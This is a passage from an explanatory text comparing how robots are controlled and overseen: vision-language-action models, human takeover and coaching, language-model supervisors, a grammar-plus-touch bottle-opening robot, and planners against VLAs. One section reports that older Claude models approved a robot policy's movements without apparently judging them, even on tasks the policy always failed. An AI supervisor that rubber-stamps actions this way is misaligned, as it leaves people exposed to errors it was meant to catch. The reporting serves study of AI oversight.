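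π0.7 can also transfer a skill to a different robot. Physical Intelligence had recorded people folding T-shirts with a small two-armed robot, and then gave π0.7 control of two heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry recordings at all. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the model succeeded as often as expert remote operators who were trying the task on those arms for the first time. The operators had an average of 375 hours of experience. They were working with unfamiliar, imprecise equipment, so the result doesn't mean that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand. But a symbolic planner would have needed a working `fold` controller for the new arms before it could plan anything.

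Commercial use is further along than these experiments might suggest. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader filling a dump truck with nobody inside the loader. An earlier model, π0.6, ran a laundry robot at a cleaning business without human help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The remaining 8% would be about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift, so somebody still has to be available to help.

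Success rates vary widely from task to task. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced a Google DeepMind model that controls humanoid robots from feet to fingertips. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives some of the company's results:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
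| | Pick up objects from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo humanoid, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Handle a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Franka Duo arms with grippers | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

The robot is much better at removing a bulb than at putting one in, probably because it has to line up the thread before screwing the bulb in. On 10 November, Parada announced a successor with improved dexterity and reliability (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), so these figures are from the previous model.

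Long tasks are harder than single skills. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in simulated kitchens. Xiaomi trained this VLA on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. It completed 81.9% of trials that needed one skill, 54.7% of trials that combined several skills in a way it had seen in training, and 32.8% of trials with new combinations.

As VLAs become more capable, their developers find it harder to predict what they can do. Ashwin Balakrishna, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, used to be able to guess a model's abilities from its training data. In *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can...*, a press report reprinted by BusinessGhana, Balakrishna describes being "genuinely surprised" by π0.7. Such unpredictability could put people near the robot at risk.

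### Taking over and retraining

A VLA can drift into situations that its demonstrations never covered. For example, the gripper might close a centimetre to the left of a cup's handle. Skilled demonstrators seldom miss, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the robot may carry on towards the cupboard with an empty gripper. Adding more flawless demonstrations would do little to fix this. Instead, a person can let the robot work, take over by remote control when it goes wrong, and steer it back on course. Developers can then add the recording of this correction, which starts from the robot's own mistake, to the training data.

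Physical Intelligence used takeovers of this kind to train π*0.6, which it released in November 2025. The training method, Recap, combines them with reinforcement learning, in which the network also learns from how well its own attempts turn out. The company then used the recordings from Recap to train π0.7. On folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, π0.7 succeeded as often as the separate π*0.6 models trained for each job, and sometimes worked faster.

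Such recordings contain the mistakes as well as the corrections, and a network that imitated everything would learn both. Ai and colleagues therefore label each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a particular stretch, such as missing an object or starting on the wrong subtask. Failed attempts can then serve as examples of low-scoring work. When π0.7 runs, its prompt specifies high speed, high quality and no mistakes.

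This takes a lot of labour. Someone has to watch the robot, take over in time and steer it well. People also have to label the quality and the mistakes, and developers have to retrain and retest the network. Physical Intelligence now sells part of this process as a service. Customers upload recordings, retrain a model on the company's computers, test it on their own robots and use the failures to decide what to record next. Almond, which makes two-armed robots, spent four days repeating these steps before its robot could remove the rough edges from spacers, which are small parts of the robot's own body.

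The failures show what to record next, but not which existing recordings caused them. Physical Intelligence had similar trouble explaining a success. π0.7 could partly operate an air fryer, although nobody had collected demonstrations of the task. After much searching by hand, the researchers found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related material in a public dataset. They think the model's general training on images and text from the web probably contributed too, but their explanation as a whole is a plausible guess. By contrast, Crosscheck can take only a handful of runs to find the constraints that keep an activity out of Perseverance's schedule.

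### Correcting the robot by speaking to it

The air fryer task also shows how people can correct a robot without steering it. When the researchers told π0.7 to load a sweet potato, it made a few false starts and did only part of the job. They then talked it through the task one step at a time, and it did much better.

In spoken coaching, a person gives the next subtask in place of the planning network, and the VLA carries it out as usual. At first this affects only the current attempt. After several coached attempts, the researchers retrained the planning network on the instructions, and it learned to produce the next instruction from the camera images, the overall task and the earlier instructions. The robot could then do the task by itself, and no one had to collect new remote-control demonstrations.

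Coaching is easier than taking over because anyone who can explain the task can do it, without hundreds of hours at the controls. But coaching only works if the VLA can already perform each step. Telling a robot to "pull out the basket" helps if it was about to open the wrong drawer, but not if its fingers keep slipping off the handle.

### Language models that approve each movement

A language model could replace the person who watches and corrects the robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with a simulated robot arm and 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. A VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement as seven numbers, and a language model accepted the proposal, changed it or replaced it with its own.

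Without MolmoAct, the best language model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed only 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none. Every model did far better when MolmoAct proposed movements, but each combination still did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Combinations with older models lost most of MolmoAct's ability, while those with the best supervising models kept most of it.

Mythos Preview supervised MolmoAct worse on these tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two less capable models, because it overruled MolmoAct too often. Berman and colleagues counted how often each model left all seven numbers in MolmoAct's proposals unchanged, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so most often. To check whether a model with a high count was recognising good proposals or approving everything, the researchers also created three tasks that MolmoAct failed in every trial.

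On these tasks, the newer Claude models rejected MolmoAct's proposals more often, while Opus 4 and 4.1 kept accepting them at about the same rate. The older models had apparently been approving movements without judging them, much as a person with automation bias might. Several supervisors did better than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview solved the most. The improvement was small, and because MolmoAct alone had solved nothing, even one success counted as a gain. Each model had only 36 trials, 12 for each task. The researchers work for the company that makes Claude.

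Supervising every movement is also slow. A language model usually took 5 to 15 seconds to respond when given images, and 15 to 60 seconds when the newer Claude models reasoned at length first. That delay is acceptable between movements of an arm bolted to a table, but too long for a robot carrying hot soup through a busy kitchen.

A supervising model at least leaves a written record of its reasoning. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 steered a real four-legged robot around an office, with a green crosshair in the centre of its camera image. It wrote that a small bin was to the left of the crosshair and therefore out of the way. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before people stopped the robot. The researchers could identify a likely cause from the written reasoning, but only after the collision.

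### Language models that step in when the robot is stuck

RoboHarness-Zero, Shen and colleagues' system, lets the VLA control the robot by default. The VLA gets the full instruction and works on its own for up to eight seconds of simulated time. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then uses the camera images to judge whether the robot has made progress on the current step, meaning that the hand has moved at least two centimetres closer to its target or the step is visibly complete. If so, the language model does nothing.

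If the robot gets stuck or goes for the wrong object, the language model first rewords the instruction. If that doesn't work, usually after two failed physical attempts, it can write a short program to move the arm and then return control to the VLA. In one trial, the robot had to put a tool for peeling a cucumber on a cutting board. It got stuck at the drawer, so the model told it to place "the green-handled peeler" on the board. The robot delivered a knife. The model then guided the gripper to the peeler, and the VLA picked it up and finished the task.

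Shen and colleagues ran Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in 200 kitchen scenes with and without this supervision. It succeeded in 115 scenes alone and 141 with supervision. With supervision, it succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes where it had failed alone, but failed in 11 where it had succeeded alone.

Before looking at the supervised runs, the researchers had sorted the 85 failures by cause. In 29 decision failures, the robot chose the wrong object or lost track of the steps, and supervision rescued 11 of them (37.9%). In 50 execution failures, the robot went for the right object but fumbled the movement, and supervision rescued 24 (48.0%). The other six had no clear cause, and supervision rescued two. Of the 24 rescued execution failures, 22 were on tasks that the VLA had managed in other trials. On tasks it had never been seen to complete, supervision rescued only two of ten. The VLA often seems to have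 needed another try, which may explain why a supervisor that works mainly with words rescued a larger share of execution failures than of decision failures.

The researchers also repeated the experiment without a language model, giving the VLA the same instruction again every eight seconds. It succeeded in 113 scenes, almost the same total as before, but 17 of these were scenes it had previously failed, and it failed 19 it had previously completed. A large part of any before-and-after difference is therefore due to chance. In this control run, the VLA also failed all 11 scenes that it had lost under supervision, so the supervisor may not have caused those losses, although it intervened in every one of them.

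The clearest evidence comes from scenes in which both unsupervised runs had the same result. With supervision, the VLA completed all 96 scenes that it had completed twice without it, and 22 of the 68 that it had failed twice. This suggests that the supervisor helps and seldom causes failures in scenes the VLA already completes reliably.

Whether a supervisor is worth having depends on how good the VLA is. Let *b* be the VLA's own success rate, *s* the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues, and *r* the share of its successes that survive. Supervision breaks even when

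r = 1 − s(1 − b)/b

For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, with *b* = 57.5% and *s* = 43.5%, the supervisor has to preserve about 68% of the successes, and it preserved 90.4%. If the VLA already succeeded 95% of the time, the supervisor would have to preserve about 98%, because there would be few failures to rescue and many successes to spoil. This may help explain the results with MolmoAct, which was also at its best on familiar tasks. The language models there influenced every movement, so they had many more chances to do harm. But the two experiments used different robots, tasks and models, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

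Shen and colleagues' system queried the language model an average of 71 times per trial, and waiting for the answers took up 87% of the running time. Physical recovery remained its weak point. Of the 31 trials in which the supervisor did nothing stronger than rewording, 19 succeeded, compared with 20 of the 65 in which it took control of the arm, although takeovers usually followed harder failures. In three of the lost scenes, the arm missed its grasp and could not try again because a flaw in the takeover tool kept the gripper closed.

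### What else a correction changes

Suppose the cup robot has put away a cup that was still full of coffee. Its owner adds one precondition, `(empty ?o)`, to the `pick-up` operator. The change immediately applies to every cup in every plan that uses `pick-up`. The owner can be sure without testing that the change can only rule plans out, because any plan that satisfies the new preconditions also satisfied the old ones.

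The edit can still have unwanted effects. `pick-up` applies to all objects, so the robot will no longer pick up a book unless its list of facts includes `(empty book)`. No operator in the model empties a cup, so the robot will also never remove full cups from the table. The owner can find both problems by running the planner on old tasks, without moving the robot. Such problems get harder to find as a model grows, as the Remote Agent team found when small changes to its planning model had unexpected effects elsewhere. The robot also needs a way to see whether a cup is empty, probably a neural network.

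Retraining a VLA on recordings of full cups offers no comparable guarantee. The new recordings change numbers that the network also uses for folding shirts and opening fridges, and nobody can tell from the numbers which of those skills will improve or get worse, so developers have to test them. If retraining lowered the success rate on some other task from 90% to 80%, they would need about 200 trials with each version to have a good chance of noticing. At five minutes a trial, that is nearly 17 hours of robot time per version for one task.

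Corrections that don't change the VLA are easier to track. Coaching during a single attempt has no lasting effect. Retraining the planning network on that coaching does change that network, but it outputs text, so developers could give the old and new versions the same stored images and compare their instructions. With RoboHarness-Zero, the VLA's weights stay fixed and a log can record each intervention. Shen and colleagues also tested RoboHarness-Zero with four other VLAs. In 54 trials, the VLA succeeded both with and without the supervisor, and the supervisor never intervened. In 41 of those trials, the VLA finished at exactly the same moment both times. The drawback is that the VLA learns nothing from the corrections, so it still needs the supervisor on later attempts.

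Unlike these methods, the precondition can't correct physical failures. Shen and colleagues examined 193 of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's failures from an earlier test and estimated that 43% of all its failures were wrong decisions, which a readable plan might have exposed or prevented. They estimated that in another 53%, the robot attempted the right action on the right object but physically failed. If the cup robot's gripper slips off the handle, its owner can't fix that by changing any line in its three operators.

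## The medicine-bottle robot: a grammar and a neural network in one machine

A robot that learns only from video can copy every visible movement and still fail to open a child-resistant bottle, because releasing the lock requires a downward push that is hard to see. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, built a robot that learned to open medicine bottles from recordings of both movement and force. It chose its actions with a readable grammar and a neural network that used touch. The researchers measured how much each part contributed to opening bottles and, separately, how much a display of each part helped people.

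The robot's skill is now mainly of historical interest. In *ViTacFormer* (2025), a neural network that combined vision and touch unscrewed a bottle cap and put it down in every trial, while four other models succeeded in 0% to 60% of theirs. In *Code as Tactile Supervisor* (2026), a robot with a demonstration and raw touch data failed all ten attempts at a child-resistant push-and-turn cap, but it succeeded in eight of ten when program code turned the touch data into cues such as the number and area of contact patches. The 2019 experiment is still useful because it also examined what people gain from seeing how a robot makes its decisions.

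### A grammar learned from 64 demonstrations

Edmonds and colleagues recorded people opening three kinds of bottle while wearing a glove with 26 force sensors. They collected 29 demonstrations with an ordinary cap, 23 with a cap that had to be pushed and twisted, and 12 with a cap that had to be pinched at particular points and twisted. They divided each recording into named actions, such as "grasp", "push" and "twist". This made each demonstration a sentence with actions as its words, so a program could look for the grammar behind the sentences.

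The grammar takes the form of an And-Or graph. An And-node stands for several parts that follow one another, and an Or-node for a choice between alternatives, each with a probability. The actions are at the ends of the branches. A toy version looks like this:

```
And: open the bottle
  grasp
  Or: release the lock
    push     60%
    pinch    40%
  twist
  pull
```

This grammar allows two sentences, "grasp, push, twist, pull" and "grasp, pinch, twist, pull". The robot's actual grammar was larger, partly because the gripper had to let go of the cap and return to its starting position between twists. One run took 14 actions.

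To learn the grammar *G* from the demonstrations *X*, the program tries to maximise

p(G | X) ∝ e^(−α‖G‖) ∏ p(xᵢ | G)

The product is large when the grammar makes the recorded sequences *xᵢ* probable. The other factor shrinks as the grammar's size, ‖*G*‖, grows, and the constant *α* sets how much size matters. Without this penalty, the program could score well by listing the recordings. A smaller grammar has to reuse fragments, so it can also generate sequences that nobody demonstrated.

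A reader can see from the graph which orders of actions are possible and how probable each choice is. But the grammar has no preconditions or effects. Like a behaviour tree, it stores the order of actions without the reason for it, and it does not represent the lock. It also cannot produce new actions, and the researchers designed each basic action by hand.

### A network that works from touch

The robot's gripper had far fewer sensors than the glove, so the researchers needed a way to compare their readings. One neural network compressed 80 numbers describing a demonstrator's hand, 26 for forces and 54 for the positions of its parts, into eight. A second network took four numbers from the robot, one for the gripper's position and three for forces, and converted them into the same eight-number code. To train the second network, the researchers had the robot perform individual actions, kept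 the readings from those that worked, and paired them with human recordings of the same action.

A third network used the eight numbers and the robot's current action to assign a probability to each possible next action. In effect, it estimated what a demonstrator would have done next after feeling something equivalent. It used only the current action and the latest readings, not earlier steps. None of the eight numbers has an obvious meaning, such as "the cap is down", that an overseer could check.

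### One step of the combination

The robot used a parser, a program that works out how a sequence fits a grammar, to combine the grammar with the touch network. Qi, Jia and Zhu (2018) had developed this parser for video in *Generalized Earley Parser*. A neural network estimated what a person was doing in each frame, and the parser found the most probable sequence of activities that the grammar allowed. In a video, past activities are uncertain because the network may have misread earlier frames. The robot had a record of its own actions, so Edmonds and colleagues treated those as certain and used the parser to choose the next one.

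In simplified form, each possible next action *a* gets the score

p(a | earlier actions, grammar) × p(a | touch, current action)

Suppose the robot has just grasped the cap. The numbers below are illustrative and come from an example in Edmonds's thesis, *Learning How and Why* (2021). The example is reduced here to a single step.

| Next action | Grammar | Touch | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
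| Push | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 20% |
| Pinch | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 80% |
| Twist | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Pull | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Grasp again | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

Pushing is more probable under the grammar alone, but the touch readings are much more typical of a cap that needs pinching, so the robot pinches. The full parser compares whole sequences of actions rather than single actions. It builds a tree of the sequences the grammar allows and explores the most probable branches first.

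The zeros matter for oversight because they let someone who has read the grammar rule out some actions with certainty. This grammar never allows a pull straight after a grasp, so even if the touch network gave "pull" a probability of 0.9, the product would still be zero. The network helps choose among the actions the grammar does allow, so the same reader cannot tell whether the robot will push or pinch.

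### How often the bottles opened

The robot tried to open five bottles, 31 times each, with the grammar alone, with touch alone and with both. Two of the bottles were new, one without a lock and one with a push-and-twist cap that differed in size, shape and feel from the one in the demonstrations. Across all five bottles, the robot succeeded significantly more often with both than with the grammar alone (χ² = 10.09, p = 0.0015) or touch alone (χ² = 13.01, p < 0.001). Success rates with the grammar alone and touch alone did not differ significantly (χ² = 0.13, p = 0.72).

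The combination did best on every bottle, but whether the grammar or the touch network did better depended on the bottle. The grammar did slightly better on the ordinary cap, and the touch network did better on the pinch cap, the hardest of the three in the demonstrations. The grammar worked about as well on new bottles as on similar familiar ones, while the touch network did much worse on the new ones. A new push-and-twist cap needs the same steps as an old one but produces different forces.

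*Feeling the Force* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2017) reported these success rates for an earlier version of the robot. An attempt counted as a success if the bottle opened, even if the robot took extra or unnecessary actions. Each rate comes from roughly 20 attempts.

| Bottle (2017 version) | Grammar alone | Touch alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 65% | 22% | 78% |
| Push and twist, in demonstrations | 39% | 35% | 83% |
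| Push and twist, new, one twist enough | 57% | 43% | 93% |
| Push and twist, new, needs repeating | 30% | 17% | 61% |
| Pinch and twist | 11% | 12% | 35% |

The researchers traced the poor result on the pinch cap to the grammar. The gripper had no force readings before it touched the bottle, so the grammar alone determined the first action after the approach. The grammar selected "pinch" only about 15% of the time because pinching was rare in the demonstrations. Whenever the robot started with a pinch, it opened the bottle.

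This is a good example of a readable part helping people find the cause of an error. They could see the probability in the graph, and could also see from it how to correct the error. *Feeling the Force* proposes adding the type of bottle to the grammar, so that the robot could favour pinching for a pinch cap. However, the people who found the cause had built the robot, and their explanation doesn't show that a pharmacist or a nurse could have found it.

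### What 150 students saw

For the human experiment, Edmonds and colleagues recruited 163 psychology students and excluded 13 who failed a test of whether they understood the touch display. The other 150 were in five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos of the robot, one in which it opened a medicine bottle and one in which it failed to open the same bottle. The groups differed in what accompanied the videos:

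- One group saw only the videos.
- The symbolic group also saw the grammar's action sequence, which updated as the robot worked.
- The touch group saw a picture of the gripper's palm that changed from green to red as the force increased.
- The combined group saw both of these displays.
- The text group read a short summary at the end of each video. After the success, for example, it attributed the result to three pushes and two twists. The researchers wrote these summaries themselves.

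The students then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. Next, they watched a new video of a successful run, without any display. The video stopped after each action, and the students picked the robot's next action from eight options. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

| Group | Average trust rating | Correct predictions |
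|---|---|---|
| Video only | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Touch display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Symbolic display | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Combined display | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The groups differed overall in trust (p = 0.026) and prediction (p = 0.017). Compared with video alone, the symbolic and combined displays each raised trust (p = 0.027 and p = 0.019) and improved prediction (p = 0.004 and p = 0.002). The touch display had no significant effect on either. The text summary improved prediction (p = 0.036) but not trust, and the symbolic and combined groups both trusted the robot more than the text group did.

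### Whether explaining and performing came apart

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that most improve its performance are not necessarily the ones that most increase people's trust in it. Touch was important for opening the hardest bottle, but showing students a display of touch did little to increase their trust. The symbolic display accounted for most of the gain in trust. The researchers therefore recommend that robots include parts that people can understand as well as parts that perform well.

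That general point is sound, but the evidence for a divergence in this robot is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Overall, the grammar and the touch network opened bottles about equally often, so neither clearly performed better. Although the symbolic display did better than video alone and the touch display did not, the symbolic and touch groups did not differ significantly in trust or prediction. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, or the apparent one could be due to chance.

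The choice of bottle may also have put the touch display at a disadvantage. The text summaries mention pushing and twisting, so the videos probably showed a push-and-twist cap, but touch had its clearest advantage on the pinch cap. Students might have learned more from the force readings if they had watched the robot work on that cap.

The symbolic display also does not fully explain the robot's decisions. In the worked example, it could correctly list "pinch" as the next action, but the viewer would not learn that the grammar had ranked "push" higher and the touch readings had reversed that ranking. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, such a display is only partly faithful, because it leaves out the evidence that determined the choice.

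### Trust that the robot had earned

All five groups saw the same robot succeed once and fail once, so the higher trust ratings came from the displays. A rating of 82 may reflect the robot's actual reliability better or worse than a rating of 72. To find out, the researchers would have had to show the same displays with a good robot and a bad one and check whether trust rose only for the good one.

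This is a common weakness in research on explanations. *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020), a review of work on robots and other agents with bodies, found that researchers studied trust more than any other measure, and did so by asking people. Nine of the papers it lists found that explanations increased trust, one found no significant effect, none found a decrease, and eight did no statistical test. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) argues that trust should match what the robot can do, and that researchers should combine ratings with a measure of behaviour, such as how much people rely on the robot.

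Edmonds and colleagues also measured how accurately people predicted the robot's actions, but they treated this as another form of trust because people trust a machine more when they can predict it. That link is doubtful, since someone can predict that a robot will drop a cup and trust it less for that reason. The text group also became better at prediction without trusting the robot more.

### What the prediction result still supports

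The results on prediction are more convincing than those on trust. Five groups make ten possible pairs, and the more pairs researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. A strict correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by ten, to 0.5%. None of the differences in trust meets that threshold, but the improvements in prediction with the symbolic and combined displays both do. The symbolic group outscored the video-only group on prediction by 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 27.

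The students made these predictions after the displays had gone, so they had learned something they could apply to a new run. They may simply have learned to expect a push on the cap, which is hard to see, after watching the word "push" appear several times. The text summaries also mentioned the pushes, which could explain why they helped even though the researchers, not the robot, wrote them. If so, students learned more from the displays about the usual steps for opening the bottle than about how this particular robot made decisions.

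That knowledge is still useful for the first of the four oversight tasks, predicting what the robot will do. It might also help with noticing errors, since a person who expects a push can spot that it is missing. But the prediction video showed only a successful run, so no one had to notice an error, find its cause or intervene, as people do in more recent experiments on supervising robots. Even with the best display, students got more than a third of the actions wrong.

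Some evidence also suggests that prediction tests can miss what matters when a machine makes a mistake. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given level. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, and it explained its answers either by showing similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, people correctly predicted the AI's answer 64% of the time with either kind of explanation.

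In another experiment, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, they still answered correctly 63% of the time when they saw similar meals, but 48% when they saw a list of ingredients. Yet they trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients. Neither the prediction test nor the trust ratings had shown which explanation better protected people from the AI's errors.

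Researchers could make the same comparison with medicine bottles, although watching a robot arm is different from judging a photograph. They could show people a run in which the robot is about to twist a cap without having pushed it, and count how many press the stop button in time.

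## Planners against vision-language-action models: Tower of Hanoi and TiPToP

The grammar and the touch network in the medicine-bottle robot controlled the same gripper, so that experiment could not show whether a robot with a readable plan works better or worse than one without. In 2026, two research groups compared whole systems, each testing a planner with neural perception against a VLA from Physical Intelligence. One group used a simulated puzzle, and the other worked mostly on real tabletops. The planner won both times, but the systems differed in many ways besides readability, so the scores are hard to interpret.

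### A puzzle with exact rules

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Duggan and colleagues replaced the discs with coloured blocks and the pegs with three areas on a table, which a simulated robot arm could handle more easily. With *n* blocks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three blocks take seven moves and four take 15.

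The VLA was π0, an early Physical Intelligence model. The researchers trained it further on 300 script-generated recordings, half of them complete three-block games and half starting from random legal positions. One version of the model received a single instruction, "Play Towers of Hanoi", and had to choose the moves itself. Another received one step at a time, such as "Pick the red block", from the shortest correct plan.

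The neuro-symbolic system trained on only 50 demonstrations, each showing a single pick-and-place move rather than a complete game. It had to learn both the rules and the movements.

### From a graph of demonstrations to PDDL

Lorang, Lu and colleagues describe the learning method in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025). Each demonstration takes the table from one state to another, and the system stores a picture of each. A person labels the change, for example "MOVE", and compares pictures to decide whether the new state matches one the system already has. The person needs no knowledge of planning. The states and moves form a graph, with a node for each arrangement of blocks and a labelled link for each move. With three blocks and three areas, the graph has 27 nodes, because each block can be in any area and the rules fix the order within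 a stack.

A program then merges any nodes that allow the same moves with the same consequences. Next, a logic solver searches for the simplest set of facts and operators that would produce a graph of exactly the same shape. The solver can infer the rule about sizes from the missing links. No link puts a large block on a small one, so the set must include a fact about pairs of blocks that rules out such moves.

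For the Tower of Hanoi, the solver found one operator. Its raw form is above, and the researchers' translation is below:

```
MOVE(x1, x2, x3)
  needs:    p1(x1,x1)  p1(x2,x2)  p1(x2,x3)  p2(x1,x2)
  changes:  not p1(x1,x1)  not p1(x2,x3)  p1(x2,x1)  p1(x3,x3)

MOVE(x1, x2, x3)
  needs:    clear(x1)  clear(x2)  on(x2,x3)  greater(x1,x2)
  changes:  not clear(x1)  not on(x2,x3)  on(x2,x1)  clear(x3)
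```

The operator moves block `x2` from `x3` to `x1`. The solver gave the symbol `p1` two meanings. Applied to two different objects, `p1` means that one is on the other, and applied to the same object twice, it means that nothing is on top of that object. A person who knows the game can work this out, but the raw operator is hardly more readable than a small neural network.

A wrong name for a symbol would not affect the planner's plans, but it could mislead an overseer. In a simulated kitchen, Lorang and colleagues translate one condition for moving an object as "greater", which would mean that a pot has to be greater than the stove it stands on. It is unclear in what sense that could be true. The operators reflect how the planner decides, but people add the names afterwards as an explanation.

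The method also assumes that the graph is complete. If the demonstrators never made a legal move, the solver could treat that move as forbidden. The researchers cite earlier work in which the solver still worked when some links were missing or incorrect. The solver took almost no time on the simplest task and about a day on the kitchen task.

The operators also simplify the neural networks' task. When the arm moves the red block to the right-hand area, its controller receives only the positions of that block and that area relative to the gripper. The system divides each move into four stages (reaching the block, grasping it, carrying it and releasing it) and trains a small network for each.

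### Scores and energy use

Duggan and colleagues ran 50 trials of each task with each system.

| Result | π0, one instruction | π0, correct plan supplied | Neuro-symbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Time for training | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |

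Training the neuro-symbolic system took roughly a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, about one-eightieth of the 19 kilowatt-hours used to train the end-to-end VLA. The VLA's figure leaves out the original training of π0. The neuro-symbolic system also ran without a graphics processor and used about a tenth as much energy as the VLA per three-block game.

### How much of the gap came from planning

A rough calculation, which Duggan and colleagues do not make, suggests that the gap between the VLA and the planner on three blocks may come from failures on individual moves, rather than from the VLA being unable to work out the puzzle. If each move succeeds with the measured single-move rate *p*, regardless of what happened on earlier moves, a game of *k* moves succeeds with probability *pᵏ*.

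| System | Three blocks: predicted | Measured | Four blocks: predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, one instruction | 38% | 34% | 12% | 0% |
| π0, correct plan supplied | 3% | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Neuro-symbolic system | 93% | 95% | 86% | 78% |

With three blocks, the predictions are close to the results for all three systems. A system that fails one move in eight will lose most seven-move games, even with a correct plan. The version given correct plans still lost every game, about as expected given its low single-move success rate. Duggan and colleagues also report that the VLA failed mainly because its movements were inaccurate. It often tried again after a missed grasp, then missed again.

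The assumption that moves are independent is doubtful. Many of the end-to-end VLA's games ended within the first two moves, and most games that got past that point succeeded. If errors were independent, they would be spread more evenly, and the VLA would complete about 60% of the steps on average. It completed 49.6%, so the close match for the VLA may be partly luck.

The same explanation doesn't fit the four-block results. At 87% per move, the end-to-end VLA should have won about six of 50 games, but it won none. Both versions of the VLA failed almost immediately, apparently because they repeated the movement they had learned from three-block games. With three blocks, the first move takes the smallest block to the right-hand area, but with four it takes that block to the middle. The block reached the middle only when the gripper accidentally dropped it on the way past.

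The version with correct plans made this mistake even though its instruction named the middle area. An overseer would have read a correct plan while the robot did something else. In the neuro-symbolic system, the plan determines which positions the controller receives, so when the plan names the middle area, the controller has no information about the right-hand one. This also helps explain why a fourth block caused so little trouble. The planner could apply the same operator to the new block, and each controller still dealt with only two objects.

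The three-block result should therefore be attributed to readability as well as execution. The operators specified which objects mattered for each movement, which probably contributed to the 99% success rate on single moves. Neural networks still generated the movements.

### What else favoured the neuro-symbolic system

The neuro-symbolic system had fewer demonstrations but more help. A person had labelled the transitions, and the training data listed the feasible ones, which comes close to stating the rules of the game. A user specified the initial and goal states for the planner at the start of each game, and a trained object detector gave the system the positions of the blocks. The VLA had to infer all of this from images and recordings.

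A software setting may have put the VLA at a further disadvantage. The standard training program for π0 converted absolute positions into relative movements, but the recordings already contained them. Duggan and colleagues kept the setting to match the published procedure. They report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern, but give no separate scores.

Tower of Hanoi suits a planner unusually well because its rules are complete, a single operator covers every move, and the blocks keep their shape. The experiment took place entirely in simulation, without dirt on the table or wear on the blocks.

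### TiPToP: a planner for ordinary objects

In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a planner of the same name on snacks, toys and coffee pods that it had no descriptions of beforehand. The system needs no recordings of robots. It combines existing neural networks for perception with task and motion planning, which searches for steps and movements together.

Suppose someone tells the robot to "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". The table holds two trays, two packets of these crackers, several other snacks and a can of Sprite that blocks one of the packets. TiPToP handles this in three stages.

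A camera on the robot's wrist takes a pair of images from slightly different positions. One network estimates the distance to every point, another generates possible grasps, and a third finds the objects' outlines. A vision-language model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, names the objects and translates the instruction into a goal that a person can read, in this case one packet on the left tray and one on the right. The program then encloses each object in a convex hull, a simple solid shape without dents.

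A symbolic planner lists possible sequences of steps without specifying grasps, positions or arm postures. One sequence picks up each packet and puts it on a tray. A longer one moves the Sprite can first. For each sequence, TiPToP generates a large batch of candidate grasps, positions and postures, then adjusts them all at once to remove collisions and unstable placements. The shorter sequence fails because the can blocks one of the packets, so TiPToP tries the longer one and finds a solution. A motion planner then computes the arm's complete path.

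**Execution.** The arm follows this path to within about five millimetres. It doesn't look again.

An overseer can therefore read the goal and inspect the whole movement before the arm starts. In six timed scenes, perception and planning took between 7 and 21 seconds, long enough to look over a short plan. The VLA in the comparison, π0.5-DROID, produces only about one second of movement at a time.

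### TiPToP against π0.5-DROID

π0.5-DROID is a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 with extra training on 350 hours of demonstrations from the same type of robot. Shen, Kumar and colleagues compared the two systems in 28 scenes.

| Type of scene | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
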